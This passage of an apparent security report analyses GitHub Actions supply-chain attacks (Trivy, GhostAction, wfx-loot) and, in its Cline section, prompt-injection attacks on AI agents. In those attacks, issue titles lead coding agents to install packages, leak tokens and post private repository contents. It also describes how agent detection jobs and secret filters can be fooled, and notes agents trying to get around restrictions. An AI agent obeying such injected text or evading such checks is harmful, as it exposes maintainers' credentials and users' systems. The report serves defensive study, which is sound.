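The team had removed the malicious files by the morning of 20 March, but at 15:43 UTC on 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub without going through GitHub. Around 21:40 the attacker also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The Docker images stayed up for about ten hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had pulled the affected tags since the evening of the 19th.

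The advisory on GitHub says the attacker used Docker Hub credentials compromised separately. The attacker could have stolen these credentials from the release job on 19 March, or through the workflows pushed to tfsec and the other projects. Aqua says those workflows were meant to steal such credentials, but it had not confirmed that they succeeded. Three days after the attack, Aqua still had not cancelled the credentials.

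The attacker also made it harder for users to learn what was happening. Somebody used aqua-bot to delete the public discussion of the February theft. When people started a new discussion, dozens of accounts filled it with empty praise within half a minute.

Aqua says its commercial products were not affected, because it builds them on separate systems outside GitHub. Robert points out that no outside audit of this separation has appeared.

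### TeamPCP, and the unproven link to February

Aqua attributes the March attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Part of the malware carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua acknowledges that anyone could have written that label, but the targets and hosting also resembled the group's earlier work, so the attribution is plausible.

It is much less clear that TeamPCP carried out the February theft. The advisory calls the March attack a continuation of the earlier one and refers to "the attacker" throughout, but its evidence suggests only that whoever struck in March used credentials from the February break-in. The thief could have sold or shared those credentials, and several people may have taken them, since two accounts ran code in the same vulnerable workflow.

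Both attacks read the runner's memory, but that doesn't establish a common attacker either, because the February script credited a publicly available tool. In Trivy's audit log, the country code, browser identification and stolen token connect MegaGame10418 with hackerbot-claw, but no comparable evidence connects either account with TeamPCP. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that an AI agent carried out the March attack.

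### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

Stolen publishing tokens let an attacker move from one project to the next. By 24 March, Aqua was warning users to treat any exposed npm publishing token as actively compromised, because attackers were already using such tokens to spread malware. Robert reports that the security company Aikido had found a worm, CanisterWorm, spreading through npm this way.

On 23 March, Wiz identified a compromise of the GitHub action for KICS, a scanner for infrastructure configuration files, and attributed it to TeamPCP. KICS belongs to Checkmarx, another security company, although Aqua's post describes it as an Aqua product. Aqua calls the attack "parallel" and does not say that the attackers used a credential stolen through Trivy. The link from Trivy to KICS is therefore less well established than the KICS compromise and its attribution.

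LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many different AI models, was compromised at about the same time, around 25 March according to Reed (2026). The vulnerability record for the Trivy attack, as GitLab reproduces it, cites LiteLLM's security notice and the Python community's advisory on the package. These citations officially link the two incidents, but they do not identify the credential that the attacker used. The record also cites the communications company Telnyx, whose Python library Reed lists as compromised two days after LiteLLM.

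Timing alone would be poor evidence of a connection, because Reed's list of attacks from those twelve days also includes the one on axios, which he attributes to a North Korean group.

### What a sound rotation would have required

Robert concludes that a botched rotation is worse than none. That goes too far, since each credential Aqua did revoke was one fewer for the attacker to use. He is right that the announcement of 1 March gave users false confidence for 18 days. The overlap shows what Aqua needed to do differently, and in what order:

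1. Close the entrance, by removing the vulnerable workflow. Aqua did this on 1 March.
2. Stop all workflows in the organisation, so that no job can read a secret while the work is going on.
3. List every credential that the stolen ones could reach. For an organisation-wide token this means the secrets of every repository it could write to, plus registry passwords, marketplace tokens and signing keys.
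4. Revoke all the old credentials before creating any new ones, and check that each has stopped working.
5. Look for anything the intruder left behind, such as new workflows, branches, tags, access keys, self-hosted runners or poisoned caches.
6. Create the replacements from an account and a computer that the intruder has not touched, and give each only the access that one job needs.
7. Restart the workflows, and search the logs for use of the old credentials since the first theft, which here means 27 February and not the day of discovery.

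The fourth step is the most disruptive because nothing that needs a credential works between revocation and replacement. Trivy would have been unable to publish releases or update its vulnerability database. Six scheduled jobs failed in a row when aqua-bot's token stopped working, and a full rotation would have caused many more failures. CircleCI had faced a similar choice in 2023 and replaced its machines before asking customers to store new secrets.

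Signing keys take longer to replace, as HashiCorp learned after the CircleCI breach. Proulx found that the key for Trivy's Linux packages dated from 2019 and that Aqua had not replaced it after the February theft. The job on 19 March then wrote the private key to the runner's disk.

The sixth step would have made the others easier. Robinson recommends giving automated jobs the least access they need and, where possible, short-lived credentials. If each of the 33 workflows had held its own narrow token, the thief would have gained access to only one job's work, and Aqua would have had far fewer credentials to revoke.

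After the third intrusion, Aqua reset everything, and none of the credentials issued before the reset is still valid. In the closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised on behalf of the maintainers for failing to protect Trivy's supply chain and for responding less effectively than they should have.

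## GhostAction and wfx-loot, 2025–2026: workflows planted from stolen accounts

In March 2026, the intruder at Aqua used a stolen token to push workflows that read the secrets of tfsec and other projects. Between September 2025 and November 2026, attackers used the same technique from thousands of stolen GitHub accounts, in campaigns that researchers named GhostAction and wfx-loot. Each account already had permission to change the project's code, so the attackers did not have to find a badly written workflow.

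GitHub's restrictions on pull requests from forks do not apply to such an account, and GitHub runs any workflow the account pushes as the project's own. According to Wiz, a planted workflow can read any repository, organisation or environment secret that it references.

GitHub does not show a secret's value after it has been saved, even to the repository's owner, so a thief who logs in has to plant a workflow to get it. A single stolen token can expose the secrets of every repository its owner can write to, because the thief can plant a workflow in each one.

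### September 2025: the first GhostAction wave

GitGuardian (2025) discovered GhostAction on 5 September 2025 while investigating FastUUID, a Python package that LiteLLM and other projects depend on. Three days earlier, someone had used the maintainer's account to add a workflow called "Github Actions Security", which sent the project's PyPI token to an outside server. The attacker had found the token's name in FastUUID's real publishing workflow and copied it into the new file.

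PyPI made the project read-only that day, and the maintainer removed the workflow 19 minutes later. The attacker had not published anything with the token, which suggested that FastUUID was not the main target. GitGuardian then searched its records of GitHub commits and found similar workflows in 817 repositories, pushed from the accounts of 327 users.

GitGuardian reported 3,325 leaked secrets, most commonly Docker Hub credentials, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It could not see what reached the attacker's server, so it probably counted the secrets named in the planted workflows, and the true number may be lower. Affected developers confirmed that attackers were already using their AWS keys and database credentials, so some secrets were certainly stolen.

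When GitGuardian began warning the owners, the workflow was already gone from 100 repositories, and GitGuardian posted public warnings in 573 of the others. On 9 September the attacker pushed about 500 more commits, almost all of them to repositories from the first wave. Many owners had evidently not yet revoked the attacker's access.

### A year later, GitHub holds most of the runs

GhostAction returned on 31 August 2026. By 30 September, the attacker had pushed the workflow to 772 public repositories belonging to 373 users and organisations. The workflow referenced 2,577 secrets in total. These are GitGuardian's figures, reported in The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). In 92 cases, the attacker only had to put a new server address into a workflow left over from 2025, according to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language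 article *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*.

This time, GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the planted workflows from running. GitGuardian examined 3,669 workflow runs and found that 499 had executed. It confirmed the theft of 26 secrets, which ENTER.CO says came from 13 repositories.

GitHub had introduced its hold on suspicious runs on 28 July. Because a stolen account may have the write access needed to approve a run, GitHub accepts approval only through an authenticated web session (GitHub, 2026). Someone with only a personal access token can push the workflow but cannot approve the run. A thief with a session cookie, like the one taken from CircleCI's engineer, might be able to do both.

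Comparing September 2025 with September 2026 comes close to a before-and-after test of the hold. The attacker used much the same method on a similar number of repositories, and GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets fell from 3,325 to 26. The counts are not directly comparable, because the 2026 count includes only confirmed thefts. But even if only a tenth of the 2025 secrets reached the attacker, that would still be more than ten times the 2026 count.

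The hold protected the secrets but did not remove the attacker's access. By 5 October, only 124 of the 772 repositories had been cleaned up, and the other 84% still contained a sign that someone else could write to them.

### October 2026: the larger wave

A much larger wave began on 7 October. The next day, someone used the account of Takashi Kitao, who created the game engine pyxel, to push a workflow to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, the account of Henry Wu, another open-source developer, was used to push the same workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) notes that some of the affected repositories had been inactive for a decade, so the attacker was probably working through every repository each account could reach.

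The new workflow also looked for credentials outside GitHub's secret store. According to Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026), it searched source code and Git history for keys to cloud and AI services. Git keeps earlier versions of every file, so the search could find a key that a developer had deleted years ago but never revoked.

By 9 October, Socket had identified more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories. GitGuardian later counted about 1,900 accounts, more than 30,000 repositories and 3,174 targeted secrets. Nobody knows how many of the secrets the attacker obtained. The workflow ran in some repositories, but GitHub began blocking it on 9 October, and the attacker obtained no secrets in further waves on 10 and 12 October. The hold had been in place since July, so GitHub had apparently not recognised the new version at first.

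Socket and GitGuardian both treat the October wave as part of GhostAction, while Infosecurity Magazine calls it "reminiscent" of the earlier campaign. The attackers used the same method, the same disguise as a security check and one of the same workflow names. These similarities do not establish that the same people carried out both attacks, because anyone could have copied a workflow from a public repository.

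In November, the attacker behind wfx-loot inserted code into GhostAction's workflow files in more than 100 repositories. The security company Aikido still thinks different people probably ran the two campaigns.

### wfx-loot: a probe, a theft and a clean-up

wfx-loot began at about 12:45 UTC on 10 November 2026, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* (2026). Stolen accounts opened pull requests titled "docs: dependency audit notes", which did no harm themselves but told the attacker whether a token could write to the repository.

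Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* named the campaign after labels in the attacker's code. Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and probes in 61,764 repositories. About one in six probes went to a repository that the account did not own but could access as a collaborator or organisation member.

If the token and the repository's settings allowed it, the attacker then pushed a shell script of about 1,500 lines. They usually inserted it into an existing workflow, but sometimes created a new workflow on a short-lived branch or made the script run during `npm install`. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the attacker also hid the code in shell scripts that a project's builds already ran. The attacker did this to Nextcloud's Docker repository.

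As soon as the job started, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the run and its logs, usually within a minute. Often the only trace was a gap in the workflow's run numbers. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that 92% of the probe pull requests were still open, so most owners had probably not noticed even the visible part of the attack.

TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that Aikido initially confirmed that the script had run and sent out credentials in 1,835 repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives a later count of about 1,970 confirmed executions and about 66,500 probes. Both totals are probably too low, because they exclude private repositories and the attacker deleted the logs.

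The script also accidentally got into one package on Packagist, the PHP registry, and two versions of a Go module, because those projects release packages automatically after a change. The Go versions contained it only in a workflow file, which Go does not run when building the module. At least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages, but Aikido thinks the attacker mainly wanted CI secrets.

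At first, the script sent stolen data to the attacker's own servers. From about 05:30 UTC on 12 November, new copies sent it only to a Telegram chat. Blocking the published server addresses would not have stopped these copies, but an egress filter that allowed only approved sites would have stopped both versions unless the project had approved Telegram.

### Where the tokens came from

The attacker used valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in GitHub Actions. StepSecurity traced 173 of the probes, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app run by the hosting company Fly.io. These tokens let the app act for users who connect their GitHub accounts to Fly.io. StepSecurity does not know how the attacker got the tokens and found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. Most of the probes used other credentials, such as personal access tokens.

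Accounts hit by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot. Different groups may have bought or found the same stolen tokens, which kept working because their owners had not revoked them.

A third campaign supports this explanation. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an attacker who had planted more than 13,500 branches from over 850 compromised accounts since mid-September. Fifty-seven of these accounts had also been hit by Megalodon, an attack in May that affected more than 5,500 repositories (ThaiCERT, *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories*, 2026).

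McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's tokens to malware on people's computers and others to earlier supply-chain attacks, including the one on Trivy. A token stolen from a runner in March could therefore give an attacker access to other projects' runners in September, so owners need to revoke the token that let the attacker in as well as the secrets the workflow could read. These findings do not prove that wfx-loot's tokens came from the same places.

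### Cloud access that survives rotation

At Trivy, some stolen credentials kept working because the rotation was incomplete. After wfx-loot, a project owner could replace every known secret and still leave the attacker with access to the project's cloud account.

Suppose a project deploys to AWS with OIDC tokens instead of an AWS key stored in GitHub. Its jobs use an AWS role, a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. The role's trust policy lists who may take it on, and the maintainers have written that policy to accept only jobs from their own repository.

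The wfx-loot script ran inside one of those jobs, so it could request an identity token and assume the role just as the real deployment step does. If the role had permission to change access rules, the script rewrote the role's trust policy to accept any AWS account. The attacker could then assume the role from their own AWS account without GitHub or any of the project's secrets, so rotating those secrets would not shut them out.

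On Azure, the script added federated identity credentials to the victim's applications. Such a credential is a rule that sets which outside identity tokens Azure accepts. It contains no password or key to rotate, so the attacker's rules let workflows in the compromised repository sign in even after the owner had rotated every secret. The attacker would still need to run a workflow there, so revoking their access to GitHub should block this route until they find another way in.

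| What the attacker left behind | Why rotation misses it | What the owner has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A changed trust policy on an AWS role | it contains no secret | whom each role accepts, and whether the maintainers intended that |
| A federated credential on an Azure application | it contains no secret | every outside identity that each application accepts |
| A new long-lived AWS access key | it is not on the owner's list of known keys | all keys created since the first malicious run |

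According to Help Net Security, owners have to check every cloud account tied to the affected workflows. The cloud provider's logs are especially useful because a GitHub token does not let an attacker delete them. In the Gheist attacks, AWS logs showed that workflows had run from planted branches and assumed AWS roles, although the attacker had deleted the runs from GitHub.

The script could make these changes only where the job's cloud permissions allowed them. A role that can upload a new version of a website but cannot edit access rules or create keys would have prevented the changes, though the attacker could still have altered the website.

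### What the counts show about approval gates

| Campaign | Attempts counted | Confirmed results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, 31 August to 30 September 2026 | 3,669 workflow runs examined | 499 executed | 13.6% |
| GhostAction, same period | 772 repositories with a planted workflow | 13 lost secrets | 1.7% |
| wfx-loot, first count | 61,764 repositories probed | 1,835 ran the script | 3.0% |
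| wfx-loot, later count | about 66,500 probes | about 1,970 executions | 3.0% |

wfx-loot appears to have succeeded almost twice as often per repository, but a probe was only a test of access. The attacker pushed the script to far fewer repositories, so the success rate of the actual attempts must have been higher than 3%. Cybernews reports more than 28,000 commits with the message the attacker used when editing existing workflows. Measured against those commits, 1,970 executions would be about 7%, although some repositories may have received several commits.

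GitHub's hold was in place during both campaigns. GhostAction added a separate file with a recognisable name, while wfx-loot mostly changed workflows and scripts that projects already used. That may have made wfx-loot's runs harder to tell from ordinary builds, but this is a guess. Neither Help Net Security nor Cybernews quotes a statement from GitHub on wfx-loot, and it is unclear how many of the campaign's runs the hold stopped.

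Gheist provides clearer evidence that the hold works when GitHub recognises an attack. Every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, and the same attacker's workflows ran there. Hours later, in some organisations, someone used stolen cloud credentials to look through the secrets stored in AWS.

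Other safeguards are weaker because an attacker with a stolen token can get past them. Many projects accept a change only after automatic tests report success, but the wfx-loot script forged those reports. Gheist's workflows also requested secrets from each of a repository's protected environments. An environment would have withheld its secrets only if the maintainers had required a reviewer's approval or restricted which branches could use it.

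The workflow controls that GitHub introduced in June let an owner allow contributors to write code but not start workflows. This could stop someone who has stolen a contributor's account. It would do much less against the five-sixths of wfx-loot's probes that went to the stolen account's own repositories, because an owner would normally have both permissions.

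## Cline, 2026: an AI agent in the runner takes instructions from a stranger

The attackers behind GhostAction and wfx-loot needed accounts that could already write to a project. At Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, a stranger could run commands on a build machine by opening an issue, which is a public bug report. An AI agent in one of Cline's workflows read the title of each new issue and could act on instructions in it. In February 2026, someone used a stolen token, probably leaked through this agent, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

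### Why an environment variable no longer helps

An AI agent passes text to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, and gives the model the result, repeating this until the task is complete. The available actions, called tools, may include reading a file, posting a comment or running a shell command. The model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's text as one block of text, so it may follow an instruction in the stranger's part.

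The title check at Nx mixed instructions and data in a similar way, but its maintainers could fix this reliably by putting the title in an environment variable, which a shell can treat as plain text. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Google's Gemini CLI project put issue titles into environment variables before passing them to its AI agent. Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido, describes a test in which instructions in an issue still led the agent to publish the job's credentials. Daelman used a private copy of the project and test credentials.

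An agent with a shell also saves an attacker the work of getting code into the job. At TanStack, the attacker had to send a pull request with a program for the workflow to build. With an agent, the attacker can describe a task in ordinary sentences, and the agent will write the command and run it with the job's credentials.

### What Cline's triage agent could do

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow to triage each new issue by reading it, sorting it and sending a first reply. It used `claude-code-action`, Anthropic's action for running its Claude models in a workflow. According to Daelman, this action normally runs only for people with write access to the repository. Cline turned that restriction off for everyone, presumably because most people who report bugs are outsiders.

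The workflow pasted the issue's title into the model's prompt. It also gave the agent tools to run shell commands, read and change files, and fetch web pages, according to *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, one of the two researchers in the PyTorch case.

Khan tested the workflow in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key and changing little except the logging. He wrote an issue title that presented installing a package as a routine step before triage. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every attempt. The package's install script ran before the model could inspect it.

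The maintainers had limited the job's credentials. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), published by Cline, says the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Its only stored secret was an Anthropic API key. A stranger who took over the agent could have run up a bill but could not have published anything from that job.

### From the triage job to the release tokens

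The build cache gave an attacker a way out of the triage job, as at Ultralytics. Cline's nightly release jobs, which held the publishing tokens, restored their dependencies from the same cache. Willison (2026) points out that keeping the release secrets out of the triage job should have limited the damage, but the shared cache connected that job to the release jobs.

GitHub doesn't let anyone overwrite an existing cache entry, but in November 2025 it had begun to delete the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then save poisoned ones under the same names. GitHub's June 2026 rule on cache writes would have prevented this.

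Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, but the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. npm can limit a token to a single package, but Cline published its nightly and production versions under the same package name. Khan recommends a separate package and publisher for nightly builds.

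After the disclosure, Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. That approval protected the production workflow but would not have stopped someone who had copied a nightly token and published from their own computer.

### What somebody did with the flaw

Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system on 1 January 2026 and also sent an email. He wrote to a developer a week later, to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and to the company's security address again on 7 February. He received a ticket number but no other answer, and published his findings on 9 February.

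By then someone had probably already used the flaw. Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reconstructs the events from a public archive of GitHub activity. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an account called glthub-actions, with a lower-case L in place of the first i, opened an issue on Cline's real repository. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the account's fork. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

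The title closely followed Khan's tests and used the same invented package name. Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public until recently, so the person behind the account very likely copied it from there. Khan had also published Cacheract, a tool that automates cache poisoning. His tests and tool made the attack easier, but Cline had received his report almost four weeks earlier and could have removed the danger by deleting one workflow.

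Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed and, unusually, the final step of `actions/checkout` produced no output. Khan recognised this as a sign of Cacheract failing to modify that action correctly.

These findings fit together well, but not every step has direct evidence:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title leads Cline's agent to run outside code | demonstrated | Khan's tests in a copy of the repository |
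| Somebody sends such a title to the real project | happened | the issue of 28 January, which Bargury recovered |
| Poisoned files reach the nightly release jobs | inferred | the failed runs that Khan found |
| The npm token leaks from a nightly job | inferred | somebody later had a working token |
| Somebody publishes an unauthorised version with that token | happened | Cline's post-mortem |
| The person who opened the issue also published the release | inferred | no other suspect is known |

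SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Khan did not run the later steps against Cline himself, though he says he had used the same cache technique in several other disclosures.

### The wrong token

Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline tokens for npm and Open VSX. He forwarded the information to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid.

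According to Rizwan, this was true of the tokens for the two extension marketplaces but not of the npm token. Someone at Cline had deleted a different npm token and left the stolen one active. The team then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none in use even though the stolen one was still valid.

Cline had also checked every release since 21 December and found none that it had not authorised. This showed only that nobody had published with the token yet. To find out whether the token still worked, the team would have had to try logging in with it or compare its fingerprint with that of the token they had deleted. Khan's warning gave them a specific reason to do so a week before somebody used the token. Cline now requires this kind of check.

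### Eight hours on npm

At 3:26 AM Pacific time on 17 February, somebody published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program with an added install script that fetched OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Hackerbot-claw was later reported to use OpenClaw too. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 AM, deprecated the bad one seven minutes later, and revoked the right token.

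StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected is uncertain because one person or automated build can download a package several times.

The security company Endor Labs judged the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service, as The Hacker News also reports. Cline's assessment was similar. Both fairly describe the harm done but understate the danger, because an install script can run anything. The attacker could have taken credentials from each of those machines, as the Nx malware did.

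The extension was a much larger target, with more than five million installations by Cline's count. If the thief took all three publishing tokens from the nightly job, they could have sent an update to those users at any time before 9 February. Cline's audit found no unauthorized updates.

Bargury concludes with high confidence that the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The harmless package supports this, as does the account's other known target, a New Relic test repository whose owners had invited researchers to look for flaws. But a legitimate researcher would not normally install software on thousands of strangers' computers, and the archive shows who opened the issue but not who used the token three weeks later.

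Cline now publishes to npm through OIDC and keeps no long-lived npm token. Had it done so earlier, there would have been no forgotten token to use on 17 February. OIDC would not have protected the nightly job while it was restoring poisoned files, because malware there could have requested its own credential, as it did at TanStack. Cline addressed that risk by removing the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

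### Other companies' agents

Daelman had described this kind of mistake in December 2025, the same month Cline added its workflow. He found it in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and in those of at least five Fortune 500 companies. Google fixed the Gemini CLI repository within four days of his report.

The number of exploitable workflows is less certain than these names suggest. Daelman says only some of the workflows he found have a confirmed attack route, and some can be attacked only by a collaborator. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such problems, claims to have shown the first real case, but that claim is less important than the pattern Aikido describes, which Cline then repeated.

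By default, neither Anthropic's action nor OpenAI's Codex action runs for people without write access. To make Codex vulnerable, maintainers have to change that default and also weaken a setting that normally removes the agent's administrator rights. With Claude Code, Daelman found that opening the workflow to everyone was almost always enough to leak a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. The workflow did not even have to paste the stranger's text into the prompt, because the agent could fetch it with its own tools.

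In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University disclosed a similar attack called Comment and Control. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The Gemini agent posted its own API key in a public issue. Guan reports that he also got past three extra defences GitHub had added, which filtered the agent's environment variables, searched its output for secrets and restricted its network access.

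The companies accepted the reports and paid bounties. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, and Guan says Google paid $1,337. None published a security advisory or requested a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known flaw. Guan told The Register that some users had pinned a vulnerable version (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Those users would not get a fix automatically, and without an advisory they had little reason to look for one.

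A Claude-based code reviewer at Ambient Code reportedly recognised hackerbot-claw's planted instructions and refused to follow them, but Khan's less conspicuous request at Cline worked every time. A refusal protects a project from one wording, and a stranger can easily reword the request and open another issue. Bargury found that glthub-actions opened and closed several more test issues in the three days after its first.

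### An agent without keys

GitHub designed GitHub Agentic Workflows on the assumption that the agent will sometimes follow hostile instructions. A maintainer describes a task in ordinary language, and a tool turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that all parts of a normal Actions job share "a single trust domain", so an agent with a shell could find the job's keys.

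The new design splits the work among containers and jobs, and keeps the credentials away from the agent:

| Part | Credentials | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | none, by design | reads the repository and proposes changes |
| API proxy | the key for the AI model | passes the agent's requests to the model |
| Tool gateway and its tool servers | a GitHub token and the keys for other tools | look up information for the agent |
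| Detection job | no right to write to GitHub | examines the agent's proposals |
| Output jobs | permission for the type of change each one makes | apply the proposals that passed |

The agent can use programs installed on the runner, but its container covers selected parts of the disk with empty folders. The agent can reach only approved network addresses. It reads issues and code through the gateway, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools.

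When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, the system saves the request in a file. After the agent stops, the system applies fixed rules to check that the maintainer allowed this type of request and that the agent hasn't exceeded a limit, such as three pull requests. It also removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. The detection job then gives the file to another AI model with instructions to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, no output job starts until the detection job has approved the requests.

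GitHub also filters what the agent reads. On public repositories, the gateway by default passes on only content from owners, members and collaborators. An earlier version did not apply this rule if the workflow logged in through a GitHub App, but GitHub reports in its release notes that it closed this gap. The filter is a strong protection against strangers, but a triage agent like Cline's has to read what strangers write, so a maintainer who wants one probably has to loosen the filter.

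If Cline had used this system with the filter lowered, Khan's title might still have led the agent to install his package, because maintainers can approve package registries and other download sites. The install script would then have run in a container with no publishing token, no Anthropic key and no permission to write to GitHub. But GitHub's diagram shows the agent's job restoring and saving a cache, so the system would also have needed the June rule or a release job that restores no cache.

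### Which attacks remain

GitHub's documentation describes several limits. The design fails if somebody breaks out of the container, or if a maintainer gives one of the trusted parts too powerful a token. The API proxy hides the model's key but does not check which program in the agent's container is sending a request, so a stranger's code could still use the model at the project's expense.

Some of the checks have weaknesses too. The step that removes secrets looks for exact matches, so, like log masking, it can miss an encoded value. The detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions. It reads text that a stranger may have influenced, so an attacker could try to write text that fools both the agent and the detection job. GitHub's *Threat Detection* sensibly describes the job as an additional layer of security.

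In July 2026, the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows that needed no stolen key. A workflow started when somebody assigned an issue to a person, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The researchers hid instructions in a public issue. The agent followed them, read a private repository in the same organisation, and posted its contents in a public comment.

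Accounts differ on what was at fault. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a product flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the problem, and says GitHub had not documented it.

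Both explanations are partly true. A GITHUB_TOKEN works on only one repository, so somebody must have given the agent's tools a broader credential, and a narrower one would have prevented the leak. But the agent had permission for everything it did, both reading the private repository and posting comments. A filter that searches for secrets would also miss private source code, because it doesn't look like a password.

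Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier attack of the same kind and names three conditions that make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send information out. A public triage agent always meets the last two because it reads strangers' issues and replies to them. Its owner can still deny it access to private data.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which defines how the agent's proposals reach the output jobs, was still a working draft on 1 October.

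### Where an agent resembles a build step, and where it does not

The comparison with an ordinary build job is almost exact for Cline's workflow. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The rest of the attack used weaknesses that earlier cases had exposed, including a cache shared with the release job, a nightly token that could publish production versions, and a runner that could contact any address.

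Much of the advice for build jobs therefore applies to agents unchanged. Maintainers can run the agent in a job without valuable secrets, limit its token to one repository, and restrict its network access. Khan's first recommendation to Cline was to remove the agent's shell and its tools for changing files, which a triage agent hardly needs.

The comparison is weaker for reviewing what will run. A maintainer can read a build script in advance and pin it to a hash, so that later runs use the same commands. An agent's workflow file sets its instructions and tools, but the model chooses the commands during the job, partly in response to text that did not exist when the maintainer reviewed the file. Pinning the action and naming an exact model do not change this. GitHub's system compensates by checking the agent's proposals after the agent has finished.

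An agent may try to get around a restriction even when no attacker has prompted it to, whereas a build script that can't reach a file normally stops with an error. GitHub expects this of agents, describing them as "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means", and records their network requests and tool use so that maintainers can investigate afterwards.

The other difference is that an agent needs some access to be useful. GitHub's default rule for forks works because a test job can run with a read-only token and no secrets. An agent has to reach its model, and a triage agent also has to read a stranger's words and act on them in public. GitHub's system puts trusted programs between the agent and each of these abilities. This keeps the credentials from being copied, but someone who controls the agent's instructions can still misuse the abilities.

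Cline decided the convenience was not worth the risk and removed its triage agents. It says any future ones will have read-only access and no shell. An agent with those limits could summarise an issue for a maintainer but could not reply to the person who opened it.

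## How common the weaknesses are and what each control stops

Cline, Nx and Trivy each kept a dangerous workflow in a public repository. Researchers can collect public workflow files and estimate how common such mistakes are, usually by checking the files with a program. Almost every project runs some outside code. *On the GitHub Actions Language* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Decan and Mens, 2026) found that 94.2% of 171,194 workflows from well-used repositories call at least one action.

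A weakness in a workflow file does not necessarily lead to a theft, because the job may hold nothing valuable or a setting outside the file may block the attack.

### Tokens with more rights than the job needs

In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) examined a sample of 382 workflows from active Java, Python and C++ projects. Of these, 71.2% set no permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN. They assume that such a token can write to everything, which overstates the danger because newer repositories start with a read-only default. A workflow file does not show which default applies, so the safety of these workflows depends on a setting outside the file.

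In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) compared the permissions of 12,915 jobs from highly starred repositories with a published list of what individual actions need. They estimated that 46.3% of the jobs were overprivileged, meaning that at least one step held a permission it did not use. A job can meet this definition even if at least one step needs each of its permissions.

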